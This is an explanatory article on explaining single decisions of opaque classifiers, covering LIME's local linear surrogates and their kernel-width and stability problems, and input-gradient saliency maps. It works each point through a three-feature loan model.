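# Explaining single decisions of opaque classifiers: local linear models, input gradients and feature influence

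## What it means to explain one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a chest X-ray as diseased or healthy, or a loan application as approved or refused. Developers usually train a classifier instead of writing its rules by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers on a large set of past cases. The trained program is often accurate, but it is also often too complex to understand. A random forest can combine a thousand decision trees, and a neural network can run an image through millions of multiplications, so even the engineers who built them may not know why they made a particular decision. A classifier is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works.

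One option is to avoid opaque models and use a decision tree or a short list of rules, which a person can read directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that this sacrifices too much accuracy and flexibility in most real applications, though they accept that an opaque model may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation. They prefer to keep the accurate model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision computed after training, without changing the model.

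*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick) lists three reasons for explaining a decision: to expose harms such as discrimination, to catch errors in the input (a wrong entry in a credit file, for instance), and to show a person how to reverse an adverse decision. There is also a legal reason, which *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) points out: the EU's AI Act contains an article on a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from those who deploy AI in high-risk settings. The operator, meaning the person who deploys, supervises or acts on the classifier's decisions, has a more immediate need. For example, a doctor whose software predicts flu has to decide whether to act on the prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue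 counted against it, and can check this against medical knowledge.

### From features to a decision

A feature is one part of the input that receives a score: a column in a table, a pixel, a patch of an image, or a word. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one number between 0 and 1 for each class. If those numbers add up to 1, they are class probabilities. The operator then makes a decision by comparing a class probability (or some other score) with a threshold and, for example, approving everything above it. Most explanation methods explain the number rather than the decision. This matters because a feature can change the number a lot without moving it across the threshold.

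An attribution is the list of scores, one per feature, that a method returns for one decision. Each score has a sign and a size. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's first example is a Titanic passenger to whom the model gives a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for an average passenger. Being female accounts for the rise, while the third-class ticket has a negative score and being an adult has a slightly negative one. A reader can take in these three scores at a glance.

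A loan model, also with three features, is small enough to work through by hand:

f = 0.8 × min(salary + savings, 1) + 0.2 × record

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, "record" stands for the applicant's repayment record, and the lender approves any score above 0.5. The "min" makes salary and savings substitutes. Once they add up to 1, increasing either doesn't change the score. The applicant has a value of 1 for all three features and a score of 1. The table shows what happens when this applicant loses features, meaning that those features drop to 0.

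| Features lost | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | approve |
| salary | 1.0 | approve |
| savings | 1.0 | approve |
| record | 0.8 | approve |
| salary and record | 0.8 | approve |
| savings and record | 0.8 | approve |
| salary and savings | 0.2 | refuse |
| all three | 0.0 | refuse |

This formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, so anyone can check a proposed attribution against it. Attribution is awkward here because salary and savings can substitute for each other. Losing either one alone doesn't change the decision, but losing both leads to a refusal. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe the same problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If the first value is masked, the result is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second seems irrelevant by the same reasoning, which leaves nothing to account for the result.

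### One decision and the whole model

Explaining one decision differs from describing the whole model. Before about 2008, most tools described the model by ranking features by their usefulness over the whole training set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) call this an "ensemble view" and show its limits with a classifier trained to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. Petal size mattered most, but one of the other species has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A ranking for the whole model can show that petal size is important, but not whether the classifier rejected a particular flower because its petals were too small or too large. If the ranking averages signed effects, the two directions may also cancel.

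The explanation for the loan applicant with full marks does not hold for one with a salary of 0.2 and savings of 0.1, for whom every extra 0.1 of salary adds 0.08 to the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much explanations of single decisions reveal about a complicated model, and conjectures that useful explanations exist for every input only if the model is already simple. The paper also proves that an input gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes very slightly) is uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable. Counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that gets a different decision, become informative under the stronger assumption that there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. So an operator who reads one attribution is relying on some belief about how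 smooth or simple the model is nearby, usually without having checked it.

### Query access and gradient access

The explanations an investigator can compute depend on how much access the model's owner gives them. With query access, they can submit any input and see the output. Datta and colleagues compare this to testing ordinary software, and they also assume that the investigator knows the dataset on which the system operates. Query access is enough to fill in the table above. It works for any type of model, so a company can replace its random forest with a neural network and keep the same style of explanation. The drawback is the number of queries. The number of combinations of present and absent features grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with thirty, so in practice investigators sample.

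Gradient access means that the investigator can also compute the input gradient. This normally requires the model's internal weights and an output that changes smoothly with the input. Many models don't have such an output. A decision tree's output, for example, changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Baehrens and colleagues had this problem with their iris classifier, which assigns a flower to the species of its nearest neighbours and has no smooth probability to differentiate. They fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate it and used the gradients of that classifier, so the explanation depends on how well the second classifier imitates the first.

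### Several questions in one "why"

Suppose the loan applicant asks why the model approved the application. The question could mean at least four things, and each has a different answer.

The applicant may want to know what a tiny change would do. Lowering the salary from 1 to 0.99 leaves the score at 1, while the same change to the record lowers it to 0.998. An analyst who looks only at tiny changes will conclude that only the record matters.

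Or the applicant may be asking what would happen without a given feature. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning a "subtractive counterfactual", in which people judge whether an event caused an outcome by imagining the event away. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares it to the many explanation methods that delete or replace features. A column in a table can't simply be removed, so some value has to fill it. Choosing 0 in the loan table is already a choice of reference input, the input that represents a feature's absence.

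A refused applicant usually wants to know what would reverse the decision. An applicant with a perfect record but no salary or savings scores 0.2. To be approved, they would need salary and savings that together exceed 0.375, since 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 is exactly 0.5. For the applicant with full marks, the same sum would have to fall from 2 to 0.375 before the lender refused, and changing the record alone could not lead to refusal. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) connects the reversal question with whether a feature is necessary for the outcome, and most attribution methods with whether it is sufficient. Salary is sufficient here because it secures approval by itself with a score of 0.8, but it is not necessary because savings can replace it. The record is neither sufficient nor necessary. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata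 Decisions* (2026) draws a similar line between explaining why a classifier made a prediction and explaining why it did not make another one.

Finally, someone may want to know how much each feature contributed to the score. If the applicant scores 1 and an empty application scores 0, the difference has to be divided among the features. No single query to the classifier can settle how. Someone must first decide what counts as a fair division, including how much credit two features should get when either alone would have raised the score from 0 to 1.

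These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to each can come as the same list of numbers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on a reference distribution. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a positive score does not in general imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The paper cites an analysis of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Such inferences are safe for linear models, but there is little need for post-hoc methods there.

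A single score also doesn't show how a feature acts, so equal scores don't mean that two features play the same part. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a feature's effect alone with its effect when the other features are present, and labels the result. With zeros as the reference, salary and savings are "redundant" under Oh's rules, since each has a large effect alone and none when the other is present. The record is "standalone" because its effect is 0.2 either way. On eight real datasets, the two features received different labels in 45% to 57% of pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method of dividing credit among features.

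### The model and the world

These explanations describe only the model. Querying the lender's program cannot establish whether a higher salary makes borrowers more likely to repay.

Datta and colleagues give an example of what querying a classifier can establish. A moving company uses software to screen job applicants, and in its data, gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with being hired. An analyst finds that replacing every woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves the number of women approved unchanged, but that randomizing their recorded lifting ability raises it. The software therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, which matters in a discrimination case. This is a causal finding about the software. Because the analyst changed only the applicants' recorded data, it doesn't show whether strong people make better movers.

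Flaxman and colleagues show that the two kinds of explanation can differ widely. A feature that is a consequence of the outcome can help a model predict very well, though changing it would not change the outcome. A feature can also affect the outcome but add little to the prediction. Suppose a training course helps people repay loans only by raising their salaries. A model that already has the salary column gains little from a column for the course, so an attribution gives the course a score near zero, even though taking it would help people repay. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a refused borrower. An attribution may identify income as the main factor, but it does not explain how to get the loan.

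### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a spotless repayment record might seem to a banker like a plausible explanation for the loan applicant's approval, but it is unfaithful because the model would approve the applicant even without that record. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

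Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Showing that people work better with explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

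An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so it can't be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. This is hard because, outside toy cases, nobody has the formula to compare the explanation with. Researchers instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

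### Where the methods came from

The main methods appeared within about ten years. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko scored a feature by the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature varies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the idea to all subsets of features and divided the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Baehrens and colleagues took gradients of the class probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradients to image networks and displayed them as saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels have the largest scores. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and Datta and colleagues introduced Quantitative Input Influence, which replaces features with random values and measures how far the output moves. *A Unified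 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one form, a base value plus one term per feature. Many variants have followed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) drew on 56 papers that introduce a method and concluded that every method makes assumptions about what to compare the input with or which changes to it count as local.

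## LIME: fitting a sparse linear model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only query access to the classifier. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. This formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near that input, and its coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the formula to a handful of features so that a person can read it.

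### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into parts that people recognize. These are words in a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels, in an image. The explanation refers only to these parts, though the classifier may use something different internally, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words. A row of ones and zeros records which parts are present. The original input is all ones, and a zero stands for a deleted word or a patch painted grey.

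Next, LIME randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, builds the altered text or image, and queries the classifier. It does this N times. LIME gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1. With a small σ, the weight drops so steeply as parts are removed that only copies missing very few parts influence the fit, while a large σ makes all copies count almost equally.

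LIME then looks for the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the input whose classification needs explaining |
| f | the classifier's output for one class, usually a probability |
| g, G | a candidate surrogate, and the family it comes from (here, linear models) |
| z, z′ | an altered copy of the input, and its row of ones and zeros |
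| πₓ(z) | the copy's weight, exp(−D²/σ²) |
| L | the total weighted squared gap between classifier and surrogate |
| Ω(g) | a penalty for complexity: infinite if g uses more than K features, otherwise zero |
| ξ(x) | the winning surrogate, which is the explanation |

LIME selects its K features with the Lasso, because trying every possible set of K features would take too long. The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, features enter the formula one after another, and LIME takes the first K. It then computes their coefficients by weighted least squares, without the Lasso's penalty.

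In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, Google's Inception network gave a photograph containing an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". With K set to 10, the patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

### The loan applicant

The loan model has only three features, so we can use all eight on/off versions of the applicant instead of sampling. "Off" again means a value of 0. The squared distance D² is the number of features that are off, so each one multiplies the version's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²).

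| Features off | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score at q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| salary | 1.0 | q | 0.85 |
| savings | 1.0 | q | 0.85 |
| record | 0.8 | q | 0.85 |
| salary and record | 0.8 | q² | 0.65 |
| savings and record | 0.8 | q² | 0.65 |
| salary and savings | 0.2 | q² | 0.65 |
| all three | 0.0 | q³ | 0.45 |

With these weights, each feature is off for a share q/(1+q) of the total weight, regardless of whether the other two are on or off. A feature's coefficient is the weighted average score with the feature on minus the weighted average with it off. This difference is always 0.2 for the record feature. Turning salary on changes the score only when savings are off, and then raises it by 0.8. Salary's coefficient is therefore 0.8q/(1+q), and savings have the same coefficient.

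All three coefficients equal 0.2 when q = 1/3, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.95. On either side of that point the ranking differs:

| q | Kernel width σ | Salary | Savings | Record | Report with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | record |
| 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | any one of the three |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | salary or savings |
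| close to 1 | very large | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | salary or savings |

With K = 1, the explanation of the loan decision can include only one feature. That feature is the applicant's repayment record if the kernel is narrow, and either salary or savings, which tie exactly, if it is wider. In a real run, the random samples would break the tie, so two applicants with identical files could receive different explanations.

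Both kernel widths are valid, but they measure different things, and the person who sets the width may not realize they are choosing between them. A very narrow kernel measures what happens when a single feature is removed, and in that case only the record matters for this applicant. A wide kernel averages over versions in which several features are missing, where salary and savings matter a great deal.

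### How LIME handles tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's public code handles continuous columns in a table by default. The code splits each column into four bins, each with a quarter of the training data. To generate a sample, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. A feature counts as "on" if its sampled value falls in the same bin as the original input's value. By default, the code draws 5,000 samples and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients.

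The resulting statements are easy to read, for example that a feature "between 1.5 and 7.8" raised the prediction. However, the code draws each column separately, so it ignores any correlation between columns and can produce cases that would never occur. The explanation also depends only on the bins, so two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same attribution, apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier scores them differently. A small change that crosses a bin edge can produce a very different attribution. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses "regularity" for how similar explanations are across neighbouring inputs, and "stability" for the agreement between repeated runs on one input. Binning improves regularity inside a bin but reduces it at the edges. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that drawing values within bins also adds a source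 of randomness that text and images don't have.

Researchers disagree on LIME's default kernel width for tabular data. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg give the square root of 0.75 times the number of features. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give 0.75 regardless of the number of features. For three features, these widths are 1.30, 1.50 and 0.75. In the loan example, salary and savings rank ahead of the record at the first two widths but behind it at the third.

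There is also no accepted rule for choosing a better kernel width. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the kernel should be narrow where the classifier's output bends sharply, but someone explaining an opaque classifier doesn't know where it bends. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to real data, the German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and found that slight changes in width could change the coefficients a lot.

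### The original test, running times and admitted limits

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to show which words they used. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 of each, and kept the other 400 for testing. Each classifier used at most ten features per review. LIME drew 15,000 samples for each explanation and reported ten words. On average it recovered over 90% of the words the classifier used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction, as with salary in the loan model.

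This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but the test was fairly easy. Logistic regression is already close to a linear model, and a list of ten has room for every word the classifier used. Recall also ignores the order and size of the coefficients, where the problems in the loan example arise. A later section covers the same paper's experiments with people and submodular pick, a procedure that selects a varied set of explanations for them to inspect.

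LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the parts used in the explanation may be unable to represent what the classifier responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because removing a patch leaves the tone in the rest of the image. Second, if the classifier's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's output on the samples and showing the result to the user.

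The loan example shows why that would help. At q = 1/3 the surrogate gives an applicant without salary or savings a score of 0.65, which means approval, while the model gives 0.2, which means refusal. The surrogate's R² is only 0.5, so it accounts for half of the weighted variation in the model's score. A reader who saw only the three coefficients, each 0.2, could not tell that the fit was this poor.

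### What the coefficients converge to

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the coefficients that a slightly simplified LIME would produce with an unlimited number of random samples when the classifier is itself linear. These coefficients are proportional to the classifier's own slopes and are zero for features the classifier ignores, which is the least one would want from the method.

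The relative sizes of the coefficients are less reliable. In one experiment, the model was f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. The two active features have equal and opposite slopes, but at a kernel width of 1 LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored x₂, a feature it depended on heavily.

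*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis to the default code and to non-linear models. With a very wide kernel and p bins per feature, the coefficient of feature j is

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j stays in its own bin − average output over all samples)

For a linear model, this simplifies further, and the coefficient no longer depends on the kernel width. It equals the model's slope for the feature multiplied by the difference between the feature's average in the input's own bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins.

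That gap can be zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has a value of 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5. The other three bins average −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, with a mean of about −0.83. The gap is about 3.33, so a slope of 10 gives a coefficient of about 33. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, which averages 0, and the other four bins also average 0 together. The coefficient is then 0 for any slope. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a ten-feature linear model, where moving from four bins to five pushed all ten coefficients close to zero.

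For non-linear models the kernel width matters again, and changing it can reverse a coefficient's sign, as it did for one feature of a model trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, which avoid the region where coefficients shrink towards zero, and they consider the default satisfactory. But with four bins, a sampled feature leaves the input's bin three times out of four, and a wide kernel does little to discount samples in which many features have moved. The surrogate then describes how the model behaves across much of the data, which most readers would not call a "local" explanation.

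### Why two runs disagree

Later experiments suggest that LIME is sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make it "fairly robust". *S-LIME* (2021), where the S stands for "stabilized", reports a test on breast cancer data that explained the same prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times, with 1,000 new samples each time and the Lasso choosing the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The Lasso added to the instability because its penalty raises the chance of selecting irrelevant features.

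In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found similar disagreement on images and traced it to the weights. They assumed that each patch is equally likely to be on or off, and used the default width for images, 0.25. For an image with 20 patches, a typical sample then has about ten patches missing and a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one missing patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and samples with at most one missing patch come up about twice in 100,000 draws, so almost every query is wasted.

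With so little weight in the data, the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, leaving largely noise. In the loan example, at a width of 0.25, with 5,000 samples and a penalty of 1, the record's coefficient falls from 0.2 to roughly 0.00001. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 top-ranked patches across runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The index for LIME was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples.

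Drawing more samples can reduce the variation between runs, but most of the running time goes on querying the classifier, so this may be impractical where users need quick answers, as *BayLIME* (2020) points out. The number of samples needed is also hard to know in advance. Stabilized LIME uses a statistical test to decide, which Tan and colleagues note adds substantially to the computation. Another approach replaces random samples with clusters of real training cases near the input. Repeated runs then agree, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the fit may be poor in regions with few training cases.

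Tan and colleagues build the kernel into the sampling instead. Their method keeps each part with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and gives every sample the same weight. In the loan example that probability is 1/(1+q), so at the tie each feature stays on three times out of four. With unlimited samples the method gives the same explanation as LIME, but it doesn't query the classifier on copies that barely affect the fit. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples at the default width.

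This improvement is easy to make, but it does not settle which kernel width to use, and it works poorly with very narrow kernels. At a width of 0.25, the formula gives each patch about a one in nine million chance of being switched off in a draw, so nearly every sample would be the original image. That is hard to reconcile with the stability reported at that width, unless the runs agree partly because their samples are nearly all the same. Tan and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the input instead of switching parts off. This gives samples closer to the original input and needs no reference input, but it measures the effect of small changes rather than removal.

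Other repairs estimate how uncertain each coefficient is. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, fit the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which gives a best estimate and a range for each coefficient. Their method, EAGLE, draws a pool of candidate samples, queries the classifier on those expected to reduce the uncertainty most, refits the surrogate, and repeats. In their experiments on tabular and image data, repeated runs of EAGLE agreed with each other more closely than repeated runs of several earlier variants did.

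A wide range shows an operator that the ranking may be unreliable, which ordinary LIME can't do. Computing the ranges requires repeated fitting and the assumption that the classifier is linear near the input, apart from random noise. EAGLE chooses samples by their positions and weights, not by the classifier's outputs, so it can't target regions where the classifier is nonlinear. For the loan model, the ranges would narrow around the coefficients in the table above but wouldn't show that salary and savings are substitutes.

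### Locality against fit

Gaudel and colleagues found that a narrower kernel gave LIME a worse fit when they explained a random forest trained on wine data, with the binning turned off. This is the opposite of what one would expect from LIME's premise that a simple model can approximate even a complicated one near a single input. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. In the two cases they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

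In the on/off version of LIME, samples can't get arbitrarily close to the input. Even the nearest altered copy of a photograph has a whole patch missing. When the kernel is narrower than the distance to that copy, only the original has any real weight, and the best fit to that single point is a constant.

Gaudel and colleagues' solution, smoothed LIME, switches parts of the input off only partially. For images, it draws a random value between 1 − σ and 1 for each patch, keeps that fraction of the patch's original color, and replaces the rest with black. All samples have equal weight, and σ now determines how far they can be from the original input. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the input gradient, so the explanation stays well defined at any width σ.

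The improvement in fit was often large. For a neural network that classifies engine recordings, the average R² rose from 0.10 to 0.73. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS reoffending data, the share of the features used by the model that the explanation recovered rose from 0.52 to 1.00. Decision trees and random forests gained little or nothing because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a very local explanation is empty. The method also doesn't work for text, since a word is either present or absent. On a complex network, the best width still varied between inputs; for three inputs it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

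A better local fit doesn't always give a more useful answer. If smoothed LIME reduces each of the loan applicant's features by up to a tenth, salary and savings still add up to at least 1.8, so the "min" stays at 1. The surrogate fits perfectly within that neighbourhood, with a coefficient of 0.2 for the record and zero for salary and savings, even though losing both would lead to a refusal.

### Matching the output at the input itself

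The surrogate's score can differ from the model's even without sampling error. In the first row of the loan table, the surrogate gives the unaltered applicant a score of 1.05, while the model gives 1. With equal weights on all eight versions, the surrogate gives 1.2, which is above the highest score the model can produce. More samples wouldn't help, because the fit already uses every version.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that LIME systematically misses the model's output in this way. Their own surrogate must match the model exactly at the input, a condition they call anchoring, and use at most K features. They judge explanations by "relevance error". For a yes/no classifier, this is the share of inputs that get a different decision from the original, among all inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as the original. Their anchored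 surrogates had consistently lower relevance error than LIME's.

They offer two ways to compute the fit. An exact solver finds the best surrogate for the given samples and proves it optimal. This takes seconds on small and medium problems, but the solver can't complete the proof on the largest. A faster approximate method works at every size, but the number of samples needed for its guarantee grows exponentially as the neighbourhood shrinks. The two methods' relevance errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

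Anchoring can also reduce accuracy. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the samples because, unlike an anchored surrogate, it doesn't have to match the model's score at the input being explained. On the loan model with equal weights, forcing LIME's formula through the applicant's true score of 1 changes the coefficients for salary, savings and record from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The record adds exactly 0.2 to the score in every version of the applicant, so the anchored formula gives the correct total but loses the only coefficient that LIME had right.

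Other variants replace the single straight line with a nonlinear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* samples within a small ball around the input and fits a curve made of joined segments, which reduced the error on all the datasets and classifiers it tested. The curve can follow bends that a line misses, but it no longer gives the reader one coefficient per feature.

Choosing among these repairs is difficult. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) catalogue nearly fifty variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sort them by the problem they address: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or efficiency. Solving one problem can worsen another, as when a more local method needs more queries. About half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Papers that include other variants often choose stabilized LIME or BayLIME, because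 both have public code.

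## Input gradients and the heatmaps built from them

LIME needs hundreds or thousands of queries to estimate how a classifier responds to changes around one input. With gradient access, one calculation gives the response to very small changes. The resulting input gradient has one number per feature, needs no kernel width and is the same on every run. But the rate of change at a single point may reveal little about why the output is high or low, and most of the methods in this section try to correct this.

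### Explanation vectors

Baehrens and colleagues call the gradient of the class probability an explanation vector. If a yes/no classifier gives the positive class a probability of p(x), the explanation vector at the input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. With more than two classes, the method differentiates the probability that the input does not belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry means that raising the feature weakens the prediction.

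For classifiers without a smooth probability, such as the iris classifier described earlier, Baehrens and colleagues build the smooth imitation from Parzen windows, which estimate a probability from nearby cases:

p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over cases that the classifier labels c ÷ Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all cases

Here k is a bell curve, so nearby cases count most. Its width is chosen so that the imitation disagrees with the classifier as rarely as possible. With a classifier that separates handwritten twos from eights, the imitation disagreed on 2% of test digits. The imitation uses only the labels the classifier assigns, so two classifiers that label every case alike get identical explanations, even if they work differently inside.

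Their largest example predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The features are counts of 142 molecular substructures, and the classifier outputs a smooth probability, so Baehrens and colleagues could compute its gradients directly. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations. Nine of these had positive gradients, and the tenth appeared in very few compounds. Five substructures known to counteract mutation had some of the most negative gradients, with an average rank of 138 out of 142.

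Epoxides, one of the ten harmful substructures, raised the predicted probability in almost all non-steroid compounds that contained them, but for steroids the gradient was just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. A single ranking of features for the whole model would have hidden this exception. The agreement with chemistry is reassuring, but it tests the classifier and the explanations together, so a disagreement wouldn't have shown which was at fault.

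### Saliency maps

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, too many for LIME to perturb one at a time. Simonyan and colleagues get the gradient for all of them in a single backward pass. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, continued down to the pixels. Near the image I₀, it approximates the score of class c by a linear formula:

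S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and so three gradients. The saliency map shows the largest of the three, ignoring signs:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

Bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the class score most. Simonyan and colleagues use the score before the network converts it into a probability, because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

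Dropping the sign loses information, but in photographs the sign is hard to interpret. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is worth keeping for the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which are always white on black. Smilkov and colleagues also found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, which can leave the map almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. Heatmaps of the same gradient can therefore look quite different, depending on whether the sign is kept and whether large values are capped.

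Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects, using a network trained without object locations. A map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and used colour segmentation to find the rest of it. In a 2013 competition the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning method, which was trained on object locations. So the maps often fall on the object, but this doesn't show that they are faithful, because a classifier may also rely on the background.

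### Where a raw gradient misleads

For the loan applicant with full marks, the gradient is 0 for salary and savings, because together they are well past the point where the "min" stops rising, and 0.2 for the record. Only the record therefore gets any credit, even though losing it would not change the decision.

This problem is called saturation. A feature has already had its full effect, so a little more or less of it changes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in image networks, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient at 2 is 0. This function equals min(x, 1), so it matches the loan model's "min", with x as salary plus savings.

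Baehrens and colleagues noticed a related problem at the centre of a cluster of cases, where the class probability peaks and its gradient is zero. They suggest using second derivatives, which show which feature matters but not in which direction. Second derivatives don't help where the output is completely flat, as it is for the loan applicant's salary and savings. The gradient's direction can also mislead far from the training data. Their chemistry classifier returns to a probability of 0.5 where it has no data, so near the edge of a negative region the gradient can point away from every positive example, though it is very small there.

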